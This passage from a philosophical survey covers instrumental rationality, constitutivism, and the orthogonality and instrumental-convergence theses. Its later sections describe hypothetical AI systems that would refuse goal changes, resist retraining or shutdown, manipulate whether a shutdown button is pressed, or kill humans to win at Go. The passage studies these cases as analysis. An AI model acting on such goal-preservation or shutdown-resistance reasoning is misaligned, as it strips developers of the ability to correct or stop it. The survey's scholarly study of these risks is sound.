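Michael Smith takes a different route from agency to morality. In *The Magic of Constitutivism*, he describes constitutivism as the view that we can derive an account of reasons for action from abstract premises about what action and agency are. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he rejects Gauthier's argument because it would give moral obligations only to people whose dispositions others can partly read.

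Smith also rejects part of his own earlier theory. In 1994 he argued that ideal reasoners would all come to have the same basic desires, but he now admits that he never showed this. Two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist, could each reach a coherent view and find grounds for dismissing the other's premises.

He now begins with the idea that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard. A parasite lives on a host at the host's expense, so we can rank parasites by how well they do this without approving of any of them. An agent is something that can learn about the world and satisfy its desires in it. An ideal agent has these abilities fully and uses them robustly, meaning it would still succeed if circumstances were different.

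Followers of Hume suppose that an ideal agent can have any coherent set of desires and knows fully how to satisfy them. Smith adds self-control, the ability to make oneself do what one believes one has most reason to do. In his example, someone whose desires are out of line with her judgement pinches herself, and the pain brings them back into line. Even with self-control, the ideal agent could still undermine itself over time. For example, a young man who wants only excitement may ruin the health he will need for what he wants at sixty.

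Smith therefore thinks an ideal agent needs two further desires about its own future. It wants its future self to have the abilities of an agent, and it wants not to interfere with that self's use of them. The exception is future desires that could be satisfied only by interfering with still later ones.

Other people can also prevent an agent from succeeding, so he extends both desires to cover all agents. An ideal agent wants every agent to have these abilities and, with a similar exception, wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them. It also lives among other ideal agents. Since these desires are part of being ideal, he concludes that anyone capable of having reasons has a reason to help and a reason not to interfere, whatever else they want, and that beyond this they may do as they like. He accepts that the content and weight of these reasons are very vague, and expects people to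 settle much of the detail by agreeing on social rules.

### From one's future self to other people

Even the part of Smith's argument about one's own future requires more of an agent than skill at choosing means. The sand counter expects to want the same thing tomorrow, so it can plan well without any special respect for its future desires. If it learned that somebody was about to turn it into a tree planter, wrecking the planting tools today might serve its present goal. Smith can answer that such an agent is less than ideal, because its success over time depends on its desires never changing. But he would then be judging its success by all the desires it will ever have, whereas instrumental rationality concerns the ends it has now.

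Extending the argument to other people is harder. The counter is safer if the planter wants not to interfere, so the counter has a reason to want the planter to have that desire. But the counter's own desire not to interfere makes the planter safer, not the counter. Likewise, in Smith's own example, a parasite does better if other parasites leave its host alone, but it can be an excellent parasite without leaving their hosts alone. By contrast, someone who protects her future self protects the agent whose success is in question.

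Smith replies by comparing whole conceptions of the ideal agent. On the Humean conception, an agent succeeds among others only if the others happen to want compatible things, it can dominate them, or they are too far away to affect it. Any of these conditions could easily fail. On Smith's own conception, an agent that lost its desire not to interfere would still have a reason not to, and its self-control would lead it to act on that reason, so everyone's success would be less fragile.

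This reply relies on the claim that an agent without the desire is open to rational criticism. Humeans deny this, but Smith defends it as part of the best overall theory. He prefers theories that explain at least as much with fewer assumptions, and theories on which ideal agents use their abilities more robustly.

Smith's test of robustness may imply more than he accepts. If success must be as secure as possible, an ideal agent should presumably also want only things that are easy to get. The shutdown seeker, with its switch within reach, would do very well by this test. But Smith thinks ideal agents may lead very different lives, depending on the desires they happen to have. He needs to explain why robustness requires concern for others but not modest ambitions.

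Michael Bukoski objects to the premises Smith uses to show that ideal agents have these desires, and to the claim that such desires would have any authority. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* argues that Smith has the means to answer him. But every constitutivist faces the question of authority. The counter could agree that an ideal agent would help others and still ask why it should try to resemble one.

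### Why be an agent?

Enoch put this question in its best-known form in *Agency, shmagency* (2006). Suppose some norm applies to every agent. Someone might answer that she is happy to be a shmagent, "a nonagent who is very similar to agents" but lacks whatever feature makes the norm apply. Constitutivists then need to give her a reason to be an agent, and that reason cannot come from a norm that applies only to agents.

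*The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein, 2015) explains the objection with Enoch's comparison to chess. Chess players aim at checkmate, and this aim determines which moves are correct. But if the building is about to collapse, a player should leave, however good her next move would be. The norms of chess matter to her only if she has a reason to play.

Some constitutivists answer that nobody can stop being an agent as one can stop playing chess. Christine Korsgaard says that agency is "our plight", since even choosing not to act is something one does. Silverstein finds this unconvincing, because people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. Having to act in order to stop acting does not make agency inescapable, just as having to stand up in order to leave an office does not make the office inescapable. Enoch adds that even if agency were inescapable, that would not give it authority.

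A better reply, which Silverstein develops from work by David Velleman and Luca Ferrero, depends on who is asking. An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one. People do so when they consider taking a nap, accepting a general anaesthetic or throwing themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. An agent can answer this practical question using the norms of agency, which sometimes favour giving up its agency. Something that is not an agent does not engage in practical reasoning, so it is not asking for reasons. Silverstein concludes that no one can ask a question about reasons from outside agency.

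This reply works well if being an agent requires very little. The sand counter forms beliefs, compares means and acts on the result. If that makes it an agent, constitutivists still have to derive moral norms from those activities, and Gewirth and Smith both have difficulty doing so. If being an agent also requires concern for others, the counter is a shmagent, but it still chooses means just as well and is no worse off for being called one.

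The objection may also threaten instrumental rationality. *Rationality, Shmationality* applies it to constitutivist accounts of coherence norms, which include the means-end requirement. If an agent can dismiss morality by asking why it should be an agent, perhaps it can dismiss coherence by asking why it should be rational. Defenders of morality could then say that they are no worse off than defenders of means-end reasoning. Still, the counter would count less sand if it ignored the means-end requirement, much as Caligula would lose his guards if he were unable to count, but it may lose nothing by ignoring Gewirth's principle.

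## The view that instrumental rationality is incomplete without judgement about ends

Some philosophers think agents are required to take the means to an end only if there is reason to hold that end. On their view, instrumental rationality cannot be the whole of practical reason, because its demands depend on judgements about ends. Other writers apply a similar idea to machines, and argue that a system able only to choose means would not be moral or even intelligent.

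### Korsgaard on the demand to take the means

The usual dispute is about whether reason requires anything more than taking the means to one's ends. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asked why reason requires even that. She concluded that it can do so only if it also requires us to adopt certain ends, and that it is therefore incoherent to hold that the means-end requirement is the only requirement of practical reason.

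Korsgaard argued against both empiricists and rationalists. She thought empiricists, who usually cite Hume and start from the agent's desires, could not explain how the instrumental requirement guides anyone. Suppose Kant's poisoner says he means to kill his victim, and he knows he needs poison, but he walks past the chemist's every day without going in. If his end is simply whatever he is most strongly moved to do, he has broken no rule, because his conduct shows that killing was not his end. Nobody could break such a rule, so it could not guide anyone. We can say he is failing only if we hold him to his intention while his desires pull him elsewhere, and his desires alone give us no ground for that.

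Rationalists treat the requirement to take the means to one's ends as a truth that people can recognise. Korsgaard objects that they cannot explain how it motivates anyone. She bases the requirement on the agent's autonomy, its capacity to govern itself, and thinks moral requirements have the same basis.

If this is right, people who derive all reasons from desires accept one requirement that does not come from desires, and they have no principled way to exclude others. They could avoid this problem if the requirement did not exist, and *Against All Reason* doubts that it does. Any such requirement would have to be one that we could reasonably expect people to meet and that they could also violate. The paper finds versions that meet each condition, but none that meets both. Without the requirement, however, nobody could accuse the poisoner of irrationality for never buying the poison. They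 could only point out that he will not get what he says he wants.

Neither conclusion affects what the sand counter does. It picks whatever act leads to the most counting, whether or not anything requires it to. By Korsgaard's argument, we could say that a badly built counter counts slowly, but not that it ought to count faster, unless there is some reason to count sand.

### Raz on what a goal adds

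Deciding to kill someone does not by itself give a person a reason to poison them. Yet a would-be murderer who never gets round to buying the poison seems as irrational as Kant's unwilling doctor. Raz (2005) tried to account for both points in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*.

Raz began with cases in which the reason to take a means does not depend on anyone's goals. In his example, Annabel has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She still has a reason to feed the child, so she also has a reason to buy food. He called the general rule the facilitative principle. If someone has a reason to do something, and no stronger reason defeats it, they also have a reason to carry out any one of the plans that would make it possible. On this account, anyone who can respond to reasons has a reason to help the rescue crew get the digger, even someone who wants only to count sand.

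Goals still make some difference to a person's reasons, since buying a rare stamp may have no point for someone who does not collect stamps. But Raz thought a goal can make this difference only if it is worth pursuing, and he noted that this brought his view close to Korsgaard's.

Broome's wide-scope rule seems to explain what is wrong with the dithering murderer without giving him a reason to kill. It requires him either to drop his intention or to buy the poison, and doing either satisfies it. Raz objected that a reason to do one of two things is a reason to do each of them, because doing either would satisfy it. The rule would then give the murderer a reason to buy the poison. Broome replied that you have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, and could do so by eating lunch or by killing yourself, but you plainly have no reason to kill yourself. In *Instrumental Rationality: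 A Reprise* (2005), Raz answered that strong reasons against an act do not rule out a slight reason for it.

This reply weakens his own example. If reasons can be that slight, perhaps the murderer's goal does give him a tiny reason to buy poison, though the reasons against murder overwhelm it. Raz said he had meant the murder case only as a vivid illustration of a deeper problem. The fact that a tree leans north gives nobody a reason to go north. Someone's intention to go north is also just a fact, and we need an explanation of why it should count in favour of the journey. Likewise, a patient's reason to take medicine is that the illness threatens his health, not that he has made recovery his goal.

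Raz explained the irrationality as a malfunction. He imagined a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she must make an offer, but says she never intends to make one. Whatever the merits of the car, she is not an effective agent. R. Jay Wallace had located the fault in her beliefs. She believes that she can buy the car, that she can do so only if she intends to make an offer, and that she has no such intention. Raz answered that the false belief among these does her little harm, since she is not spending any effort on the car. A malfunction can even have good results, as when it prevents a murder by keeping the would-be murderer from buying poison. His mind is still working badly, but this gives him no reason to buy the poison.

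Raz called instrumental rationality a myth because the malfunctions that affect how people pursue their ends also affect how they choose them. A weak-willed teacher may fail to care about his teaching although he believes he should. If he does care, he may still fail to write the detailed comments he knows his students need. Both failures come from the same weakness of will, so Raz saw no separate standard that applies only to means.

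Raz made this claim about creatures that can assess their ends. Many animals pursue goals and try one method after another without being able to ask whether the goals are worth having. Raz denied that human beings are just animals of this kind with extra abilities. People deliberate even about eating and finding shelter, and he thought that this transforms how they reason about means. His argument therefore leaves room for a machine that plans brilliantly but cannot assess its goal. Such a machine would be more like a very capable animal than a clever person who has no morals.

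### Sobel's defence and Raz's reply

In *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, Sobel (2005) agreed with Raz that failing to take the means to one's ends is a malfunction, but saw no need to abandon the concept of instrumental rationality. He compared it to validity in logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Similarly, we can ask whether someone follows their own view of what is worth doing without asking whether that view is correct. Experts agree more often about whether an argument is valid than about whether its premises are true, and Sobel thought people also agree more about what to do given certain ends than about the ends themselves.

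To account for the weak-willed teacher, Sobel suggested widening the concept of instrumental rationality to cover failures to adopt ends that one recommends to oneself. Raz replied that this was "just playing with words", because if the same standards govern all practical thought, calling them all instrumental does not make instrumental rationality a distinct kind. He added that the wider definition does not fit his examples, since someone who dithers has not yet recommended anything to himself.

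Raz is right about the dithering, but Sobel's comparison with validity holds however the dispute over names is settled. Failing by one's own standards is a different fault from having bad standards. Raz accepted this when he said that the murderer and the doctor can malfunction in the same way. This distinction is enough to make sense of skill at choosing means for an agent with arbitrary goals, even if human beings use the same abilities to choose their ends.

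Sobel also described a case awkward for Raz. You think it is crazy to go to a party but decide to go anyway, and then forget to bring beer. You have made a practical mistake, although you saw no value in the end the beer would have served. Raz answered a similar objection by saying that even a weak-willed person acts for some reason. Someone who guzzles chocolate against his better judgement still sees the taste as a reason to eat it. Perhaps the party-goer likewise sees something good in the party. People usually do see something good in what they choose, but the sand counter can make a mistake about how to count without seeing anything good in counting.

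Raz argued more successfully that the means-end requirement needs qualifying. He could intend to visit a friend in Covent Garden that evening without yet intending to go by bus, taxi or on foot. He could intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years and abandon the idea after ten, and he would not have been irrational even if he had never intended any means to it. Even someone who knows of only one way to give up smoking may sensibly take time to build up the resolve.

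According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, most philosophers now treat Raz's objections as part of a wider doubt about whether reason requires coherence at all. The paper itself argues that means and ends raise a special problem, because much of what philosophers call means-end reasoning is really working out what an end involves. For example, someone who intends to respect a housemate's privacy decides to knock before entering. On that occasion, knocking is what respecting the housemate's privacy consists in, rather than a means of producing respect.

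Agents with simple goals may need this kind of judgement too. The tree planter has to decide whether a seedling that will die by winter counts as a tree. That decision makes its goal more specific, but doesn't require it to ask whether trees are worth planting.

### Machines that maximise moral values

An artificial moral agent is a machine that can follow ethical guidelines by itself in situations its designers did not foresee. One popular approach treats it, at least in part, as a maximiser of expected utility. On this rational choice account, designers give the machine utilities that express suitable moral values, such as the welfare of patients, and it then chooses as any other rational agent would.

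In *Computationally rational agents can be moral agents*, Mabaso (2020) defends a version of this view for machines with limited resources. A computationally rational agent approximates the choice with the highest expected utility while making the best use of its time, information and computing power. Mabaso regards moral decisions as a complex special case of this problem.

Mabaso takes the requirements for moral agency from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. The machine must respond to its surroundings, adapt its internal states to them, and be able to change those states by its own rules without an outside stimulus. The philosopher Kenneth Himma objected that a rattlesnake would qualify. Mabaso answers that the snake acts on instinct and cannot learn moral values, whereas programmers could give a machine something like the capacity to learn them. This makes that capacity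 a further requirement, and it accounts for most of the difference between a moral machine and the sand counter. Mabaso also concedes that some moral decisions need more than rational capacities, so the machine would not be a full moral agent.

The rational choice account explains how a machine could act on moral values it already has. If someone replaced the patients' welfare with grains of sand in the machine's values, it would choose its actions by the same method. The account is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis, and Mabaso's argument that rational machines can be moral gives no reason to expect that they will be.

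Tardif, Beaudoin and Peterson (2026), in *Explaining Why Instrumental Rationality is Insufficient for Ethical Behavior*, argue that designers also need to give machines epistemic rationality, which concerns whether beliefs fit the evidence. Suppose a care robot with the right values is deciding whether to give a patient a drug that does 10 units of good if the patient has an infection and 20 units of harm otherwise. The robot carelessly puts the probability of infection at 0.9, calculates an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and gives the drug. If the evidence supports a probability of only 0.5, the correct expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, and the robot should have withheld the drug.

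Expected utility theory specifies how an agent should use its probabilities, but not how to get them from the evidence, so the call for epistemic rationality is reasonable. But epistemic rationality does little to make a machine moral. The poisoner also needs accurate beliefs about doses, and better beliefs would make him more dangerous.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want machines that also reason about what their ends should be. They build on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that designers of machines that optimise a fixed objective may, like King Midas, get exactly what they asked for and regret it. Russell proposes machines that try to find out what people want and remain uncertain about it, which gives them an incentive to ask for guidance and to let people switch them off. Wright and Sparks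 think this is an improvement, but they point out that what people want is not always good. In their view, a machine that efficiently achieves pointless ends is not really intelligent, even if people chose those ends. They ask only that machines respond to good reasons for adopting ends, not that machines be free in Kant's sense.

The sand counter can do the same things whether or not we call it intelligent. As a plan for building machines, the proposal needs some way for a machine to tell which ends are good. If engineers trained a standard of goodness into it, they could get that standard wrong, just as they could a fixed objective. The machine might also have less reason to defer to people than Russell's machine, which consults them because it is trying to satisfy their wishes. A machine looking for what is good would consult people only to the extent that it thought they knew what was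 good, and it might conclude that it should ignore an order to stop.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Whether intelligence includes judgement about ends also affects the best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument from two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would need general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow.

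Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by taking intelligence to be instrumental throughout. A chess program can beat any human without any information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its dependence on a supply of electricity. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think a machine with the general's flexibility could also consider whether its goal was worth pursuing.

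Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imagined successor to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who warn about AI expect such a system to realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Excluding this thought while allowing the first two seems arbitrary to them.

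The general is a weaker example than she first appears. She gives up the battle to win the war, so she revises an instrumental goal but keeps the goal it served. Müller and Cannon also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess because he cares about the child's enjoyment, and he presumably cared about it before the game began. In both examples, people use one goal to reconsider another. The sand counter can reconsider its plans this way, but not its only final goal.

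Both premises could instead be about general intelligence. Human beings are generally intelligent, and they sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Müller and Cannon therefore think the orthogonality thesis needs substantial new arguments to cover this kind of intelligence. Someone could argue that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting, or that a machine could know what is right without caring. Müller and Cannon reply that anyone who makes such an assumption has to defend it. Bostrom already gives the second assumption some support when he says that other desires might outweigh moral beliefs.

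### Reflecting on ends and changing them

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways reflection might fail to make a difference, and he considers each.

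| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| The machine cannot reflect on its goals. | No. A superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that people can. |
| It can reflect on them but does not. | It would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though it is unclear how often. |
| It reflects but never revises them. | It would revise them rarely or never, except in special situations such as a threat from a stronger agent. |
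| It revises them but does not act on the new ones. | No. A machine's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. |

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe so. The Go system can likewise consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games won, the claim is false and the system will reject it. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the system may accept the claim and carry on, because its only goal is to win at Go.

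Müller and Cannon's argument depends on two claims, that a generally intelligent agent can reflect on its ends and that doing so would change them. They make a good case for the first, and Häggström agrees with it. Whether reflection would change an agent's ends depends on the standard the agent uses to judge them. People have many concerns and can use some to judge others, as the smoker does when she thinks of her grandchildren. The sand counter can ask whether counting sand is worthwhile, but the only standard its goal provides is how much sand gets counted. The fact that people revise their goals is therefore weak evidence that the sand counter would revise its own.

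Häggström admits that his own case is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maker could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal by some more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that a machine which changed course for that reason never had paperclips as its final goal. This answer assumes that such a machine can have a stable final goal like making paperclips, which is part of what is in dispute.

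Häggström thinks that reflection would lead every superintelligent agent to morality only if an objectively true morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and knowing it compelled the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute all three conditions.

Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. If the true morality required producing as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligent system might kill everyone, because it could rearrange the matter in human brains to produce more pleasure. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might decide that human extinction was ethically best, though they say it would then be odd to call extinction a risk.

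Other possibilities lie between complete freedom of goals and a single true morality. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of asking where an agent's goals could settle after it had revised them. The orthogonality thesis suggests that they could settle almost anywhere, while a single true morality suggests only one place. If there were several, designers could not give a system any goal they liked, but its starting goal might still determine where it ended up.

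Häggström concludes that uncertainty about the tall order lowers the risk without removing it. Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity is still useful because it shows that the argument for existential risk needs a premise about how reflection would affect a machine's goals, though anyone who wants to rely on reflection for safety needs one too.

### Coherence and a trivial goal

The philosopher Steve Petersen has suggested that a superintelligence might move towards ethics as a result of making its goals coherent. A system with complicated goals would have to work out what they involve and how they fit together, and it might come to see no sharp line between its own goals and those of others. This would not require moral truths that motivate every intelligent agent.

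This is plausible for some agents. A woman who hates cruelty to dogs but ignores cruelty to pigs may start to care about pigs when she notices the inconsistency. But she could also become consistent by caring less about dogs. Which change she makes depends on what else she values and how strongly, so coherence alone does not favour the kinder outcome.

The sand counter has no such conflict to resolve. Its one trivial goal is clear and consistent, so it is already coherent, like Street's Caligula. If it decides that there is no important difference between itself and other agents, it may stop minding who does the counting, and even help others to count, but it will still have no interest in the tree planter's trees or in people trapped under a building. Petersen's suggestion is more promising for a system that has learned a wide range of human concerns, because some of those are already ethical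 and a search for coherence might extend them to new cases.

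## Whether a rational agent has reason to keep its goals

An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal. Omohundro and Bostrom therefore count goal preservation among the means common to many different goals, and Häggström expects, for the same reason, that reflection would rarely lead a machine to change its final goals. Gallow rejects most of Bostrom's list but calls goal preservation its most plausible item. Southan, Ward and Semler think including it is a mistake.

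### The pill

Suppose a machine's only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible, and someone offers it a software patch that would replace this goal with another. The machine expects a total of 1,000 paperclips if it refuses, but only the 10 that will come off the production line today if it accepts. It has to judge the offer by its current goal, so it refuses.

The quality of a new goal makes no difference to whether an agent has reason to adopt it. When Häggström's paperclip maker considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems, it compares how many paperclips would result from having each goal. Keeping its current goal almost always leads to more.

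*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on work by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, argues more strongly that an agent concerned only with maximising a certain utility function will never choose an action it can predict would alter that function. That claim is too strong, because the machine should take the pill if a reliable factory promised to make 2,000 paperclips in return. It should also give in to a threat from a stronger agent, the exception Häggström allows, if obeying would leave more paperclips than refusing.

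Bostrom describes other reasons an agent might have to change its goals, besides promises and threats. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, which it can achieve only by changing them. It might also delete part of a goal to save storage. Suppose a machine wants to make paperclips without harming anyone, and it is nearly certain that harming people would never yield more paperclips. The condition about harm then affects almost none of its plans, and if storing it uses memory that could help with production, the machine has some reason to delete it. Deleting it would be dangerous if circumstances changed and harming people did yield more paperclips.

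### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality, their name for instrumental rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. A stamp collector who gives up the hobby because she concludes that it is a waste of her life is being ends-rational. An ends-rational machine might likewise find good reasons to drop its goal. But people who believe in instrumental convergence usually accept the orthogonality thesis too, so they cannot assume that a superintelligent agent will judge its ends at all. To show that such an agent must keep its goals, they have to show that dropping one is a failure of means-rationality.

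The timing problem is that it is hard to say when this failure happens. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. On the first day she has the goal and does that day's painting, but she does not press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so when she leaves it half finished, she is not neglecting the means to anything she wants. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has.

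They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an agent can rationally keep its goal for that reason. They deny only that instrumental rationality forbids dropping it. If they are right, every rational agent might still keep its goals, but there is one less reason to predict this.

How convincing this is depends on how we read the means-end requirement. The narrow-scope reading requires an agent to intend whatever means it believes necessary to its end. Way (2010), in *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason*, defends a version of the wide-scope reading, which also lets the agent comply by dropping the end. Once the paperclip machine has dropped its goal, it doesn't violate the requirement on either reading, because dropping the goal satisfies the wide-scope requirement and the narrow-scope one no longer applies.

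The readings differ about the moment before, when a machine still intends to make paperclips and believes it must keep that goal to make them. The narrow-scope rule requires it to intend to keep the goal. The wide-scope rule also lets it stop intending to make paperclips. Some philosophers distrust the wide-scope rule for this reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* calls their complaint an objection to the "symmetry" among ways of escaping incoherence. Someone who gave up a lifelong ambition rather than take a short walk to the post office would satisfy the rule as fully as someone who took the walk. Anyone who thinks the first person has reasoned badly about means will want a stricter standard, and Marian might fail it too.

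### Choosing while one still has the goal

The main reply to the timing problem is that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall painted then and knows that it will not be unless she presses, so she fails to take a necessary means to her goal. What she wants on the second day is irrelevant. Similarly, a man who leaves home too late to catch his flight has already made a mistake, even if he forgets about the trip on the way to the airport.

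Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for agents to ensure they will later lack the means they need. If Marian threw away her brushes on the first evening and still wanted a blue wall in the morning, she would have set herself up to fail at something she wanted. They make an exception when the means an agent gives up is the goal itself. Means-rationality, they write, "does not prohibit setting oneself up to fail" at a goal one will no longer have when the failure comes. If Marian gives up her goal, the unpainted wall will not frustrate any goal she has on the second day.

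Expected utility theory contains no such exception. The paperclip machine assigns utilities to outcomes, and an outcome with 10 paperclips is worth 10 to it now, whatever it would want by then. Marian would leave the wall half-painted whether she lost her brushes or her goal. If the wall is all she cares about, she has the same reason to prevent both losses.

The reply is most convincing when an agent causes its goal to be removed. Suppose the pill takes an hour to work. For that hour, the machine still wants paperclips and has knowingly given up 990 of them, so it is easy to say when the failure happens.

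Simply abandoning a goal is harder to criticise. Suppose the machine can drop its goal instantly, as a person might change her mind, without first doing anything to bring this about. It then never intends to make paperclips while rejecting a means to making them, so it does not break the wide-scope rule, which forbids only such combinations. The reply still applies if the machine compares dropping the goal with its other options, because the choice is again 10 against 1,000. It does not apply if the goal just lapses, as when someone gradually stops caring about football, because nobody chose that change as a means to anything. An agent can therefore lose a final goal without any failure of means-rationality, but an agent that ranks its options by how many paperclips they produce would not choose to lose it in the original case.

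### What a goal covers

Southan has defended the paper's position by suggesting that an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still treat failure as irrelevant in any future where it no longer has that goal. This is coherent, and it fits many human wishes. Someone who plans to swim after work wants to swim only if she still feels like it by then, so she would do nothing to protect the wish. But a father's wish for his daughter to be safe does not depend on his continuing to have it, so he would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about her, however contented it would leave him.

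Whether a machine has reason to keep its goal therefore depends largely on what the goal covers. In the table, four machines that are equally good at choosing means receive the same offer.

| What the machine counts | If it refuses the pill | If it takes the pill | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paperclips, whatever it wants later | 1,000 | 10 | To refuse |
| Only paperclips made today | 10 | 10 | Neither |
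| Only failures at a goal it has at the time | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Each day's success at that day's goal | Partial success | Full success, if the new goal is easy | To take a pill that gives it an easy goal |

An arbitrary agent could be any of these machines, so instrumental rationality does not require every agent to preserve its goals. This result is compatible with Bostrom's claim, which is only that goal preservation serves a wide range of goals. The machine that counts only today's paperclips is also an unlikely kind of superintelligence. If it looked one day further ahead, it would see that the pill reduces tomorrow's output, and an agent that cannot look that far ahead would be bad at most projects, including redesigning itself.

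The machine that counts only failures at its current goals is a more serious possibility. It can competently make and carry out plans that take years, and still have no objection to losing the goal they serve. So the ability to plan ahead does not by itself give an agent a reason to keep its goals. It does give one to agents that also care how the future turns out, even if they will no longer care when it arrives. Most of the example goals in this debate, such as making paperclips, computing digits of pi and counting grains of sand, are usually understood to include this kind of concern for the future.

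Human examples can make goal preservation look more compelling than it is. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, but his belief that killing is wrong gives him a reason not to become a killer. Southan points out that the convergence thesis does not assume that there are moral truths, so its supporters cannot rely on that reason. They cannot rely on well-being either, because the thesis is supposed to cover machines that have no well-being to lose. A woman who stopped caring about her friends might have a worse life, which gives her a reason to go on caring, but such a machine has no equivalent reason. Southan accepts that there may be other grounds for expecting AI systems to protect their goals, for example that people will build them to resemble humans in this respect. Those grounds would not apply to a superintelligence unlike anything we know, which the thesis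 was meant to cover.

### Random desires and two buttons

Gallow asks how likely Sia, whose desires are random, is to keep them. In his example, she can keep her present desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead her to choose *a*. Suppose first that she cares only about the prize. If she prefers *a*, she gets it either way and is indifferent. If she prefers *b*, she gets it only by keeping her desires. Changing them is never better for her. If she is equally likely to prefer either prize and tosses a coin when indifferent, she keeps her desires with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

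Gallow also allows her to care about whether her desires change. She could then bring about three results: keeping her desires and taking *a*, keeping them and taking *b*, or changing them and taking *a*. She changes her desires only if she likes the last result best. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, the chance of this is 1/3, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. With ten prizes to choose from later, that probability would rise to 10/11.

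This bias arises because Sia's present desires would lead to a better later choice, by her present standard, than different desires would. If no later choice depended on what she wanted, each option would have only one result, and she would be equally likely to pick either. Gallow thinks the same mechanism should operate in many other decisions, but does not claim that it operates in all of them. His calculation estimates how often agents like Sia would choose to keep their desires if they ranked every future by what they want now. Because it assumes that ranking, it does not answer the timing problem.

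In another of Gallow's examples, the best way for Sia to achieve her goal is to change it. In each round, she must press one of two buttons, and her only goal is to press the left one as many times as possible. But pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes her want only to press the left one. To keep her original goal throughout, she would have to press right every time, so she would never achieve it. If she instead starts by pressing left, she advances her goal but loses it. Her new goal then leads her to press right, which restores the original goal, and she presses left again. Over nine rounds, she presses left five times.

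Sia compares the results of keeping and changing her goal in exactly the same way as the paperclip machine, so the example does not count against the reasoning in the pill case. It shows that the comparison can favour change even when nobody is threatening the agent or bargaining with it.

### Accepting correction

Developers who find a flaw in an AI system's goals may want to retrain it, or switch it off and replace it. For the machine that counts all paperclips, retraining would have the same effect as taking the pill. Gallow accepts that if Sia is likely to preserve her desires, she may be unlikely to let people shut her down to change them. He adds that this bias may be weaker than other influences on her choice.

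*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that getting from instrumental convergence to a catastrophic difficulty in shutting systems down requires substantial further assumptions. One reason is that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its final goals taken together. The same is true of preserving a goal. Suppose the machine also wants to go along with its developers' decisions, and values this more than 990 paperclips. It will take the pill if they decide it should. But it could also have a reason to protect its wish to cooperate from anyone else who tried to remove it, so the developers would have to get that wish right at the start.

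It is hard to make a machine indifferent to correction. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. They must not try to cause the pressing because a system that manipulates people into correcting it is not under their control either. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. The machine that counts each day's success at that day's goal has a similar fault. It would not resist a change of goal, but it might seek one that made success easier.

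If the timing problem is sound, a system can let people change its goals without any failure of means-end reasoning. Developers who want such a system would still have to find a way to build it, since a rational agent might also resist changes to its goals. A system indifferent to losing its goals might also give up good ones, and might let a hacker change them as readily as it would let its developers.

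## Whether agents can read each other and need each other

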